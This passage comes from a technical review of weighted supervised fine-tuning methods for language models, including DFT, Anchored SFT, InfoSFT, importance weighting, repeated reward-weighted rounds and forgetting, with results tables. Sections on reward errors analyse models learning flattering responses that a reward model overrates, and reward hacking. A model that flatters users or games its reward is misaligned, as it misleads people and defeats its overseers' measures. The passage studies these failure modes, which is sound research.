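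The other half of the analysis is more convincing. DFT gives more weight to responses that are already probable. Training then makes them more probable, which raises their weight again. If ten responses all have a probability of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10. If five of them rise to 0.9 and the others fall to 0.1, it drops to 6.1. Zhu and colleagues call the result distributional drift, and they measured a large KL divergence from the original model when they trained with DFT on medical questions.

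Their remedy, Anchored SFT, adds a KL penalty to the DFT loss:

$$L=L_{\text{DFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p)\big].$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training, and $\lambda$ was 0.05 in the main experiments. This is the forward KL divergence, which worked better than the reverse KL.

They trained Llama 2 7B on medical exam questions and Qwen2.5-7B on worked maths solutions. They also added the same anchor to ordinary SFT to separate the effect of the anchor from that of the weights. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three medical tests and five maths tests. Some of the maths averages printed in the paper do not match the individual scores, so the averages here are calculated from the individual scores.

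| Training data | Before | SFT | SFT with anchor | DFT | DFT with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 examples | 31.4 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Medicine, 30,000 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
| Medicine, 100,000 | 31.4 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| Maths, 10,000 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 27.4 | 28.8 |
| Maths, 30,000 | 12.6 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 27.7 | 27.6 |
| Maths, 100,000 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 26.8 | 30.5 |

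Training with DFT on 10,000 medical examples made the model worse. The paper's tables give inconsistent figures for how much worse, with 29.2% in some places and 26.0% in others.

### How much the anchor contributes

In maths, most of the improvement over SFT comes from the probability weights. DFT without an anchor beats SFT by 8 to 11 points, and the anchor adds another 0 to 4 points. The anchor matters more in medicine, where it adds 12.8 points to DFT with 10,000 examples, 8.9 with 30,000 and 1.9 with 100,000. We would expect this pattern from a regulariser, which helps most when data are scarce.

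But the anchor does not help SFT. In medicine, it returns the model almost exactly to its score before training, so the gain comes from combining the anchor with probability weights. The reason is unclear. DFT's weights never exceed one, so it pulls on the parameters less than SFT does, and an anchor of the same strength should hold a DFT model back more. Perhaps $\lambda=0.05$ was a poor setting for SFT. Zhu and colleagues varied the anchor's strength only for DFT.

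Another of their experiments suggests that, besides causing drift, DFT gave unlikely tokens too little weight for the model to learn unfamiliar medical facts. They replaced the KL penalty with ordinary SFT loss multiplied by $\alpha$, which changes each token's weight from $p$ to $p+\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, a token of probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.06, six times its weight under DFT. Medical accuracy ranged between 34% and 37% across settings of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 10. If these runs used 10,000 examples, as the team's other tests of settings did, giving unlikely tokens a minimum weight recovers roughly half of the accuracy that the anchor adds.

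For some models, the anchor mostly prevents damage. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.3% on the medical tests before training, 60.0% after SFT, 45.7% after DFT and 65.9% after Anchored SFT. With Qwen2.5-72B, Anchored SFT raised the score from 72.9% to 78.6%, but the comparison with SFT is doubtful. The reported SFT score is 33.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so that run probably failed for some reason other than the training method.

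The anchor raises memory use for Llama 2 7B from 39 to 88 gigabytes because the original model has to stay loaded. A version with low-rank adapters needs 41 gigabytes, since switching the adapter off recovers the original model. It scored 39.5%, compared with 42.0% for full training.

Zhu and colleagues do not compare performance on training and test questions. Their results show that a KL penalty can fix a weighted loss that has failed, but a developer could add that penalty to any loss. When a method combines weights with an anchor like this, a good test score doesn't show that the weights limit overfitting.

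### Training most on half-learned tokens

*InfoSFT* proposes a rule that gives the largest weights to tokens whose probability under the model is neither very high nor very low. The rule is based on the observation that a prompt may have many good responses, but the data contain only one of them. If experts would write a token 60% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 100% has overfitted to the sample.

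The derivation asks how far a single update should raise the probability of an observed response, if the aim is to get as close as possible to the full distribution of expert responses. Let $q$ be the model's probability for the response and $p^*$ the experts' probability. The best update raises $q$ exactly to $p^*$, which means adding

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

to the logit. If $q$ is 0.2 and $p^*$ is 0.6, the logit should rise by 1.8. If the model already gives the response more probability than the experts do, the logit should fall.

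Nobody knows $p^*$ for a particular token, so the method replaces it with a constant $\bar p$. The team estimated this from the average token probability in the models' own correct answers, which was between 0.90 and 0.95, and chose 0.93. The weight on a token is then

$$w=q\,\Big[\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\Big]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. Without that change, training would lower the probability of trivial tokens such as "is" and "of" and damage the model's fluency. The weight peaks at a probability of about 57%. It approaches zero for very unlikely tokens, though more slowly than DFT's weight does.

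The weight is zero for tokens with a probability above 93%. This does limit memorisation, whereas SFT, reward-weighted SFT and DFT all keep pushing the probability of a lone training response towards one. A 200-token response with each token at 93% has a total probability of only about one in two million. But the model would still reproduce it word for word under greedy decoding, because each of its tokens is the most probable one.

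The table compares the methods on MATH500 after training on the same kind of data that Wu and colleagues used. It shows the percentage of problems solved with greedy decoding, then the percentage solved within eight sampled attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Before | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math 1.5B | 1 | 33.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen-Math 1.5B | 8 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 77.0 | 84.3 |
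| Qwen-Math 7B | 1 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-Math 7B | 8 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 20.5 | 57.4 | 29.6 | 58.8 |

InfoSFT comes first in every row, without the loss of variety that lowers DFT's results at eight attempts. In coding, InfoSFT and DFT did about equally well on the Qwen models.

The paper also comes closer than the others to measuring a generalisation gap. SFT predicted more of the training tokens correctly than InfoSFT did, yet it solved fewer test problems. This is consistent with InfoSFT overfitting less, but predicting the next token of a written solution is a different task from solving a new problem. Measuring the gap would also require the models' scores on the training problems.

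The proof that InfoSFT's weighting rule beats SFT and DFT assumes that the model gives every expert response a probability below $\bar p/e^2$, which is 12.6% when $\bar p$ is 0.93. The tokens that InfoSFT weights most have probabilities well above that limit, so the theory covers less than the experiments do.

InfoSFT did worse than SFT when the training data required a new format. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which put long reasoning between special markers that the model rarely produced. After two epochs of SFT, it solved 52.4% of a set of AMC competition problems, compared with 47.5% for InfoSFT, 38.1% for DFT and 43.7% before training. The InfoSFT model never learned to write the opening marker. One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT scored 50.9%. On AIME, this combination solved 15 of 30 problems within eight attempts, while two epochs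 of SFT solved 13.

Wu and colleagues had found DFT nine points ahead of SFT on reasoning from the same source. They used a smaller model that specialised in maths, and their standard test stopped each answer after 4,096 tokens, while the InfoSFT test allowed about 16,000. If they kept that limit, it would have cut off some answers from a model that had learned to reason at length, which may have made SFT look worse than it was.

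### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg compute their weights by dividing a response's probability under a recent copy of the model by its probability under the starting model. The weights therefore depend on how much the probability has changed. A response that has gone from one in a million to five in a million gets five times its original weight, before any limits apply, even though it is still very improbable.

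For their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning examples. They compared the trained model mostly with published results, including those of s1.1, which other researchers had trained from the same base model with ordinary SFT.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (s1.1) | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Importance weights per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
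| Importance weights per response | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems, and Qin and Springenberg report a single run. It is also unclear how much the weights varied. Taken literally, the printed formula adds at least 0.02 to an exponent for every token, so a 1,000-token response would have a weight of at least $e^{20}$ at the start of training, and longer responses would have far larger weights. The paper mentions averaging over tokens and an overall cap, and the experiments presumably relied on one of these.

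Other teams had mixed results with the method. Wu and colleagues found that it did better than SFT on four models and worse on the smallest Llama. Zhu and colleagues found it slightly worse than SFT in coding (25.7% against 26.4%). On their medical questions it scored either 33.0% or 36.3%, depending on which of their tables is right, and it took 8.3 hours to train, compared with half an hour for SFT.

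Qin and Springenberg's experiments on simulated robots are more useful for judging reward weights, because they add weights based on an outside score first and then importance weights based on the model's own probabilities. The team first trained on only the top 10% of recorded movements by reward. They then sampled the better of these movements more often, which amounts to reward weighting, and finally added the importance weights. On mixed-quality data from three walking and hopping tasks, the average score rose from 57.6 with filtering alone to 63.5 with reward weighting and 67.2 with both kinds of weight. Almost all of the gain from importance weights came from one task. On data from expert controllers, neither kind of weight made a noticeable difference.

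In a simulated kitchen, where training examples were scarce, the scores were 45.6, 58.2 and 61.8. Most of the improvement came from the reward. The last increase, 3.6 points, is smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 6.2 and 4.1.

### Why opposite rules both report gains

Some methods reverse DFT's rule and give more weight to what the model has not yet learned. Wu and colleagues contrast DFT with focal loss, an older method for training models to detect objects in images, which multiplies each example's loss by a power of $1-p$. They argue that the main problem was underfitting when researchers designed focal loss and is overfitting now. But *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* reported gains for language models with weights that shrink as the model learns a token, and the studies cited in *DataFlex* that favoured hard examples also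 reported gains.

The table shows how strongly each rule pushes the model toward a target token, and where training ends in the example where 75% of the data has one continuation and 25% has another. The last row uses the weight $1-p$, held constant within each step as in the other methods. Only comparisons within a row matter, because multiplying a whole row by a constant is much like changing the learning rate.

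| Weight | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.99 | Final share of the commoner continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 75% |
| p (DFT) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 100% |
| InfoSFT | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0 | 79% |
| 1 − p | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 63% |

DFT removes the rarer continuation, InfoSFT stays close to the data, and the weight $1-p$ makes the two continuations more equal than they are in the data. Which method scores best can therefore depend on the test. Scoring one randomly sampled answer favours a model that concentrates its probability, while counting the problems solved in many attempts favours one that spreads it. Gains on the two kinds of test do not contradict each other, and neither shows that the model has memorised less.

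The right weight for a surprising token also depends on how well the starting model already performs in the subject. If a model is already good at maths, a surprising token in a mediocre solution often deserves a small weight. But if a model is weak in medicine, the surprising token may be the name of the drug that the example is meant to teach, which deserves a large weight. Both tokens could have a probability of 0.01, so a developer can't choose the right weight from the probability alone.

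An outside score could help to distinguish them, but simply multiplying the two weights would not work well. Suppose a good response has a reward weight of 3 and contains a crucial token with probability 0.01. DFT's rule multiplies the reward weight by the token's probability, so that token gets a weight of 0.03. A token with probability 0.5 in a poor response with a reward weight of 0.1 gets 0.05. The poor response's token would count for more in training, even though the good response's reward weight is 30 times as large.

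## Repeated rounds of weighting and errors in the reward

Developers can repeat reward-weighted SFT over several rounds. In each round, they sample responses from the latest model, score and weight them, and train on them. Each round further raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates.

### What several rounds add up to

Let $p_0$ be the starting model, and suppose training fits the reweighted distribution exactly. The first round gives $p_1\propto p_0\exp(r/\beta)$. The second samples from $p_1$ and multiplies by the same weight, so after $k$ rounds

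$$p_k\ \propto\ p_0\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r}{\beta}\Big)=p_0\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta/k}\Big).$$

So $k$ rounds at temperature $\beta$ have the same target as one round at $\beta/k$. Four equally likely responses with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, weighted at β = 2, develop like this:

| Rounds | Equivalent temperature for one round | Share of the best response | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
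| 1 | 2 | 46% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 64% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 86% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 99% | 1.35 |

A developer who chose β = 2 to preserve variety will have lost most of it by the fourth round. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, that $k$ exact rounds with any non-negative weight $w$ multiply the starting distribution by $w^k$. They also prove that if a single output has the largest weight, its probability approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

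With exact filtering, by contrast, the first round removes the wrong responses and later rounds change nothing, because a weight of 1 raised to any power is still 1. As in a single round, responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio.

Sampling noise can change that ratio. Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good and equally common, and each round trains on ten samples whose proportions the model copies exactly. If one round draws six of A and four of B, the next starts at 60% A and 40% B, and training has no tendency to restore the even split. The chance that two of the model's answers differ starts at 50% and falls by a tenth per round on average, to about 17% after ten rounds. With 100 samples per round, it would still be about 45% after ten rounds.

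Online reinforcement learning has a further bias towards common answers. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, gradient ascent on expected reward changes the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities at the rate $p_i a_i-p_j a_j$, where $a$ is the advantage. Suppose a model gives two correct answers 40% and 20% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, but the more common one gets an update of 0.16 and the other only 0.08, so the ratio between their probabilities grows. Exact filtering would keep that ratio at two to one, giving them 67% and 33%.

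### Filtering in rounds on maths and code

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran such rounds with Google's PaLM 2 models. In their method, ReST-EM, the model first writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS collection. An automatic check discards the wrong solutions, and the base model trains on at most ten of the rest per problem, so that easy problems do not dominate. The fine-tuned model then writes the solutions for the next round.

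"EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting samples and fitting a model to them. In theory, each cycle either raises a lower bound on the model's chance of success on the training problems or leaves it unchanged.

Singh and colleagues found that accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round. On new maths problems, most of the improvement came in the first round, and the larger model reached 41.0% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On new APPS problems, accuracy fell in the second round, as did the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test. The generalisation gap therefore kept widening even though every training solution had passed the check.

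They suspect overfitting to a small set of problems, since APPS has about a third as many as the maths collection. The drop could be partly noise. In another test, training on 4,000 maths problems did slightly worse than training on 2,000, which they attributed to variation between runs that they lacked the resources to measure. The widening gap is firmer evidence because it appeared in both collections.

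The gap must come from the data, because ReST-EM restarts from the base model in every round, which rules out extra training steps on the same parameters. After the first round, the model has seen correct solutions to many training problems, so it solves those problems more often and the next dataset covers more of them. Some of the new solutions may also reach a remembered answer by faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer does not catch. Both effects would raise accuracy on the training problems more than on new ones.

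The later rounds still helped in maths. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem scored 40.3%, below the 41.9% from three rounds. Exact filtering would have gained nothing after the first round, so the improvement probably came from problems that the base model rarely solved and the newly trained model solved more often. Restarting from the base model each round also worked better than continuing from the previous round's model, which gave similar APPS scores but much lower HumanEval scores.

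After ReST-EM training, the larger model beat the base model at pass@k for every number of attempts tested, so by the usual measure its answers did not become less varied. Its lead was generally largest at a single attempt. When the most common answer among 64 samples was used, it solved 48.8% of the maths problems, compared with 44.0% for the base model.

Later results are less favourable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 on MATH fell when it trained only on its own correct answers, and the filtering baseline in the DAR experiments did not improve a chat model. The Qwen model trained continuously on fresh samples, whereas ReST-EM ran for a few rounds, restarted from the base model each time and capped the number of solutions per problem. ReST-EM's starting model, PaLM 2, also had more problems left to learn than Qwen, which could already solve nearly all of them in 256 attempts.

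### Correct answers that the model rarely gives

A rare correct answer cannot be rewarded until the model produces it. With eight samples, an answer of probability 20% turns up at least once 83% of the time, and an answer of probability 1% only 8% of the time. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, call this selection bias. They prove that, of two correct answers, the one more probable at the start is at least as likely to gain probability from training. The proof concerns reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose optimum is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the result carries over to reward-weighted SFT on the model's own samples.

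They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which a correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it already had. This bias is less harmful than it sounds, because the more common answer gains more in absolute terms but the ratio stays at 20 to 1. Only the selection bias makes the rare answer relatively rarer, and drawing more samples reduces that bias.

To fix this, Gai and colleagues subtract $\gamma\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ from the reward of each correct answer, which gives rare ones a bonus. This multiplies the usual exponential weight by $p_{\text{ref}}^{-\gamma/\beta}$. With $\gamma/\beta=1/2$, the target ratio between the two answers falls from 20:1 to about 4.5:1. They limit the bonus to correct answers because a bonus for all rare responses helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500. Their full method improved both first-attempt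 accuracy and pass@k on all the models and datasets they tested. The largest gain they report is 6.7% on AIME 2024, which would be two of the test's 30 problems.

### Collapse in image models

The clearest tests of collapse under repeated reward weighting come from image generation. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned flow models on images the models had generated, weighted by $\exp(\tau r)$, where $\tau$ is $1/\beta$ in the notation used here. In one experiment, the model generated handwritten digits, and the reward was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd. Every clear even digit should receive the same reward, but at $\tau=10$ the model collapsed onto nearly identical images.

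Tiny differences in the classifier's confidence can produce this. If its confidence is 99.9% for one digit and 99% for another, their rewards are 0.998 and 0.98. The first digit gets 1.2 times the weight of the second in one round, and after 50 exact rounds it has gained about 8,000-fold relative to the second.

To prevent collapse, the team added a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They chose it because calculating the KL divergence for flow models takes a lot of compute. The penalty applies in every round, so it builds up along with the reward.

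They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large image model, to draw "a cat in the sky". The reward came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Two other methods also trained on the model's own images. One of them, RAFT, keeps only the highest-scoring output for each prompt. They measured diversity as the average distance between CLIP's internal representations of the images.

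| Method | CLIP score | Diversity | CLIP score with penalty | Diversity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.7 | 4.78 | – | – |
| Reward weighting | 33.6 | 3.47 | 35.5 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.3 | 2.05 | 30.9 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.3 | 3.26 | 32.0 | 3.63 |

Reward weighting reduced diversity by 27% without the penalty and by 12% with it. RAFT reduced diversity by 57%, so keeping only the best output did more damage than using graded weights. Some loss was appropriate here because the original model often failed to put the cat in the sky, and removing those failures also reduces variety.

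Adding a penalty raised the CLIP score by almost two points, which does not quite fit the theory. Without a penalty, exact rounds of weighting should end at the highest reward, so adding one should lower the reward. The increase suggests that the unpenalised model had converged on images with less than the highest reward. The table is also based on 64 samples per method, and the CLIP score was used both as the training reward and to evaluate the results.

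In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason why training on a model's own samples speeds up collapse. A KL penalty in such training acts only on images the model still generates, so once the model stops producing a certain kind of image, neither the reward nor the penalty can bring it back. Repeated reward-weighted SFT has the same weakness, whereas with a fixed dataset the model keeps training on the rarer examples.

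Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models with GRPO, so their experiments do not test reward-weighted SFT directly. Their method trains on a cluster of similar samples from a larger pool, which drops samples with extreme rewards. It also adds noise to the prompts and gives a reward for variety. They report 4% to 81% more diversity than competing methods at equal alignment with the reward.

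The arithmetic of repeated weighting is the same for text, but the conditions differ. Fan and colleagues trained on one prompt in the cat experiment, whereas alignment training typically covers thousands. What the model learns on one prompt can then offset or reinforce what it learns on another. The distance between images also combines differences in content and style. In maths, every solution should reach the same final answer, so only the variety of methods and wording is worth preserving.

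Language models also make it easier to stay near the starting point, because developers can calculate the probability of each response. DAR uses these probabilities to tie each round's target to the original model, with a strength set by $\alpha$. Under exact rounds, the log-ratio between two responses whose rewards differ by $\Delta r$ then settles at

$$\log\frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)}+\frac{\Delta r}{\alpha\beta}.$$

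The rounds stop sharpening the distribution once they reach the equivalent of one round at temperature $\alpha\beta$. At $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability of the best of the four responses in the first table levels off at 64% instead of approaching 100%.

### How weighting magnifies errors in the reward

If the reward model scores a response $e$ points too high, the weight becomes

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{r+e}{\beta}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}\Big)\cdot\exp\!\Big(\frac{e}{\beta}\Big).$$

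An error of one point in the reward multiplies the weight by about 7.4 at β = 0.5, but by only about 1.6 at β = 2. Over four rounds at β = 2, the error compounds to a factor of about 7.4.

Suppose 90% of the responses to a request for feedback are honest and 10% are flattering. The reward model correctly gives the honest responses a reward of 2, but it gives the flattering ones 3 when they deserve 1. After one round of weighting at β = 0.5, flattery makes up 45% of the target. The average measured reward has risen from 2.1 to 2.45, while the average true reward has fallen from 1.9 to 1.55. This over-optimisation occurred without new samples or negative weights. Du and colleagues avoided HHA's own training set because of similar scoring errors.

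Errors in the reward do the most damage over several rounds if they stay the same. If different people rated the responses in each round, their mistakes would partly cancel. Over $k$ rounds, a true difference in reward adds up $k$ times, while independent errors of equal size grow only by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. An unchanged reward model that overrates flattery will do so in every round, so that error also adds up $k$ times.

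Not every error lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score made up of true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with variances $v_q$ and $v_e$, true quality accounts for a share

$$\frac{v_q}{v_q+v_e}$$

of any improvement in the measured score. With noise half as widely spread as quality, the share is 80%. Exponential weighting on such data produces less improvement than the scores suggest, but true quality never falls. A fall requires some other pattern of error, such as high scores for a kind of response that is actually poor.

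### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues found such falls in practice. Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the small ones and tracked its score from the large one. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model.

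In both cases the true score, as given by the large model, rose at first and later fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the curves for best-of-$n$ and for reinforcement learning were close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a'-b'\log d),$$

with constants that depend on the small reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back to zero at $d=a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. The team fitted this curve on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

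More preference data helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models were barely better than chance. Training one for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the true score, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence, although this result may depend on the experimental settings.

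Repeated weighting can use up KL divergence quickly. If the rewards are normally distributed with variance $v$, $k$ exact rounds lead to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,p_0)=\frac{k^2 v}{2\beta^2},$$

so ten rounds move the model a hundred times as far as one. Gao and colleagues saw roughly the same quadratic growth over the steps of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. If reward weighting followed their best-of-$n$ curve, running twice as many rounds as the best number would undo the whole improvement.

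How far a developer can safely go depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their proof assumes normally distributed rewards and treats the problem as choosing among candidates with the help of pairwise comparisons. More KL divergence cannot help once the comparisons contain too little information to say which candidate is better.

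The experiments come close to reward-weighted SFT, although the team trained no language model on the weights. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from one language model, weighted them exponentially by the small reward models' scores, and computed the weighted average of the true reward. The weighted distribution of responses is the target for one round of weighted SFT. They repeated the measurement with best-of-$n$ sampling and recorded the peak in true reward each time.

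The peaks followed the predicted curve closely for both methods. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40% and adds about 6 nats to the KL divergence worth allowing. The same form of curve fitted when the preferences were noisy enough to change a third of the labels. The data rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they don't determine the exact formula. For the smallest reward models, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well.

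Finding the peak requires the true scores, which developers do not have. Each additional weighted round with the same reward model moves the trained model further from its starting point but adds no preference information. To go further safely, developers would have to stop between rounds to collect new comparisons, preferably of the latest model's responses.

### Do fixed data limit exploitation?

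Supporters of reward weighting can reply that a fixed dataset prevents the worst of this. In ordinary RLHF, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the reward model keeps scoring responses that weren't in its training data, and it mistakenly gives some poor ones high scores. The language model then learns to produce more of them. Reward-weighted SFT on a fixed dataset uses rewards only for responses in that dataset, so training can't search for new responses that the reward model overrates. Because the responses already exist, developers can also have people check the ones with the largest weights.

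The size of the dataset strengthens this reply. Best-of-$n$ sampling moves a model at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats of KL divergence from its starting point. When training uses the best of four responses to each prompt, the target distribution is therefore at most 0.64 nats from the model that generated them. With one response per prompt, the weights cannot favor one answer to a prompt over another.

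But using a fixed dataset does not remove errors already in the scores. The flattering responses in the earlier example were all in the dataset, and weighting still raised their share from 10% to 45%. Best-of-$n$ sampling also over-optimises, even though it only chooses among responses that the starting model wrote. The more responses it chooses from, the more likely the top scores are to be mistakes. A low temperature makes this worse because it leaves a small effective sample size, so a handful of overrated responses can dominate training.

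DPO and similar methods also over-optimise on fixed data. Rafailov and colleagues found that these methods' win rates declined along the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence against reward weighting, because reward weighting, unlike those methods' losses, discourages moving probability outside the data.

The protection ends when developers sample new responses for another round. The reward model then has to score text it has not seen, and the effects of selection multiply across rounds. Choosing the best of four responses, fitting the result exactly and repeating this five times is equivalent to choosing the best of $4^5=1{,}024$. The KL divergence rises from 0.64 nats after one round to 5.9 nats after five, which is about the limit of the range on which Gao and colleagues first fitted their curve. The reward hacking that He and colleagues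 saw when they removed the tie to the original model also occurred on newly sampled responses.

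## Other ways to limit overfitting

Sampling new responses gives a reward model more text to score incorrectly, but models that keep training on their own recent answers lose less of their existing abilities. Developers often combine reward weighting with fresh sampling, as in DAR and ReST-EM, so a benefit of the sampling is easily mistaken for a benefit of the weights. Developers can also limit overfitting by rewriting the training responses or changing the loss, and they can use early stopping and KL penalties with or without reward weights.

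### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Forgetting happens when a model loses earlier abilities while being trained on something new. Of the four faults described earlier, it is closest to the failure to generalise, because only tests outside the training data reveal it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to do maths, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. The SFT responses in maths and chemistry came from stronger models. The GRPO runs used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the new task and six tests of older abilities. As performance on the new task improved, the older scores barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply when the new task was maths.

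The best predictor the team found of how much a model forgets was $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)$, the divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a toy experiment, a small network had to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the correct parity counted as correct. The divergence explained 96% of the variance in how well the network still recognised pictures of clothing, while the size of the change in its parameters explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

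The toy task was simple enough for the team to calculate which distribution, among those with perfect accuracy, lies closest to the starting model. SFT on labels drawn from that distribution forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. That distribution is also the target of filtered SFT on the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for any reward of 0 or 1. If $P$ is the starting model's pass rate and $q$ gives only correct answers, then

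$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0^{\text{correct}})-\log P,$$

where $p_0^{\text{correct}}$ is the filtered distribution. The right-hand side is smallest when $q$ equals it.

Suppose a model gives three correct answers 30%, 15% and 5% of the time and is wrong otherwise. Filtering out the wrong answers raises these rates to 60%, 30% and 10%, a divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model. Imitating a teacher who always gives the third answer would also make the model always correct, but would move it 3.0 nats. The proof takes the divergence in the opposite order from the one used to predict forgetting, though both orders predicted forgetting well in the toy task.

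Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and makes the wrong ones less likely. To separate these two effects, the team ran two more methods on the chemistry questions. The first was filtered SFT on fresh data, which trained only on the model's own correct answers, sampled anew as training went on. It behaved much like GRPO. The second, a preference method called SimPO, made wrong answers from a fixed dataset less likely and behaved much like SFT. So the negative weights on wrong answers were not what prevented forgetting.

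### How fresh the answers have to be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, made a similar comparison with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. The SFT data were correct responses from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For the larger models, the gains on the trained task and the drops elsewhere, in percentage points, were:

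| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
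| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, its reward term amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, which are resampled at each step. In several rows it also learned less than SFT, which could by itself explain why it forgot less. That explanation doesn't apply to the last row, where the gains are similar but SFT lowered scores on other tasks by 29.2 points and REINFORCE didn't lower them. The difference also appears in ordinary conversation. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on a chat test fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after GRPO it was 42.0%.

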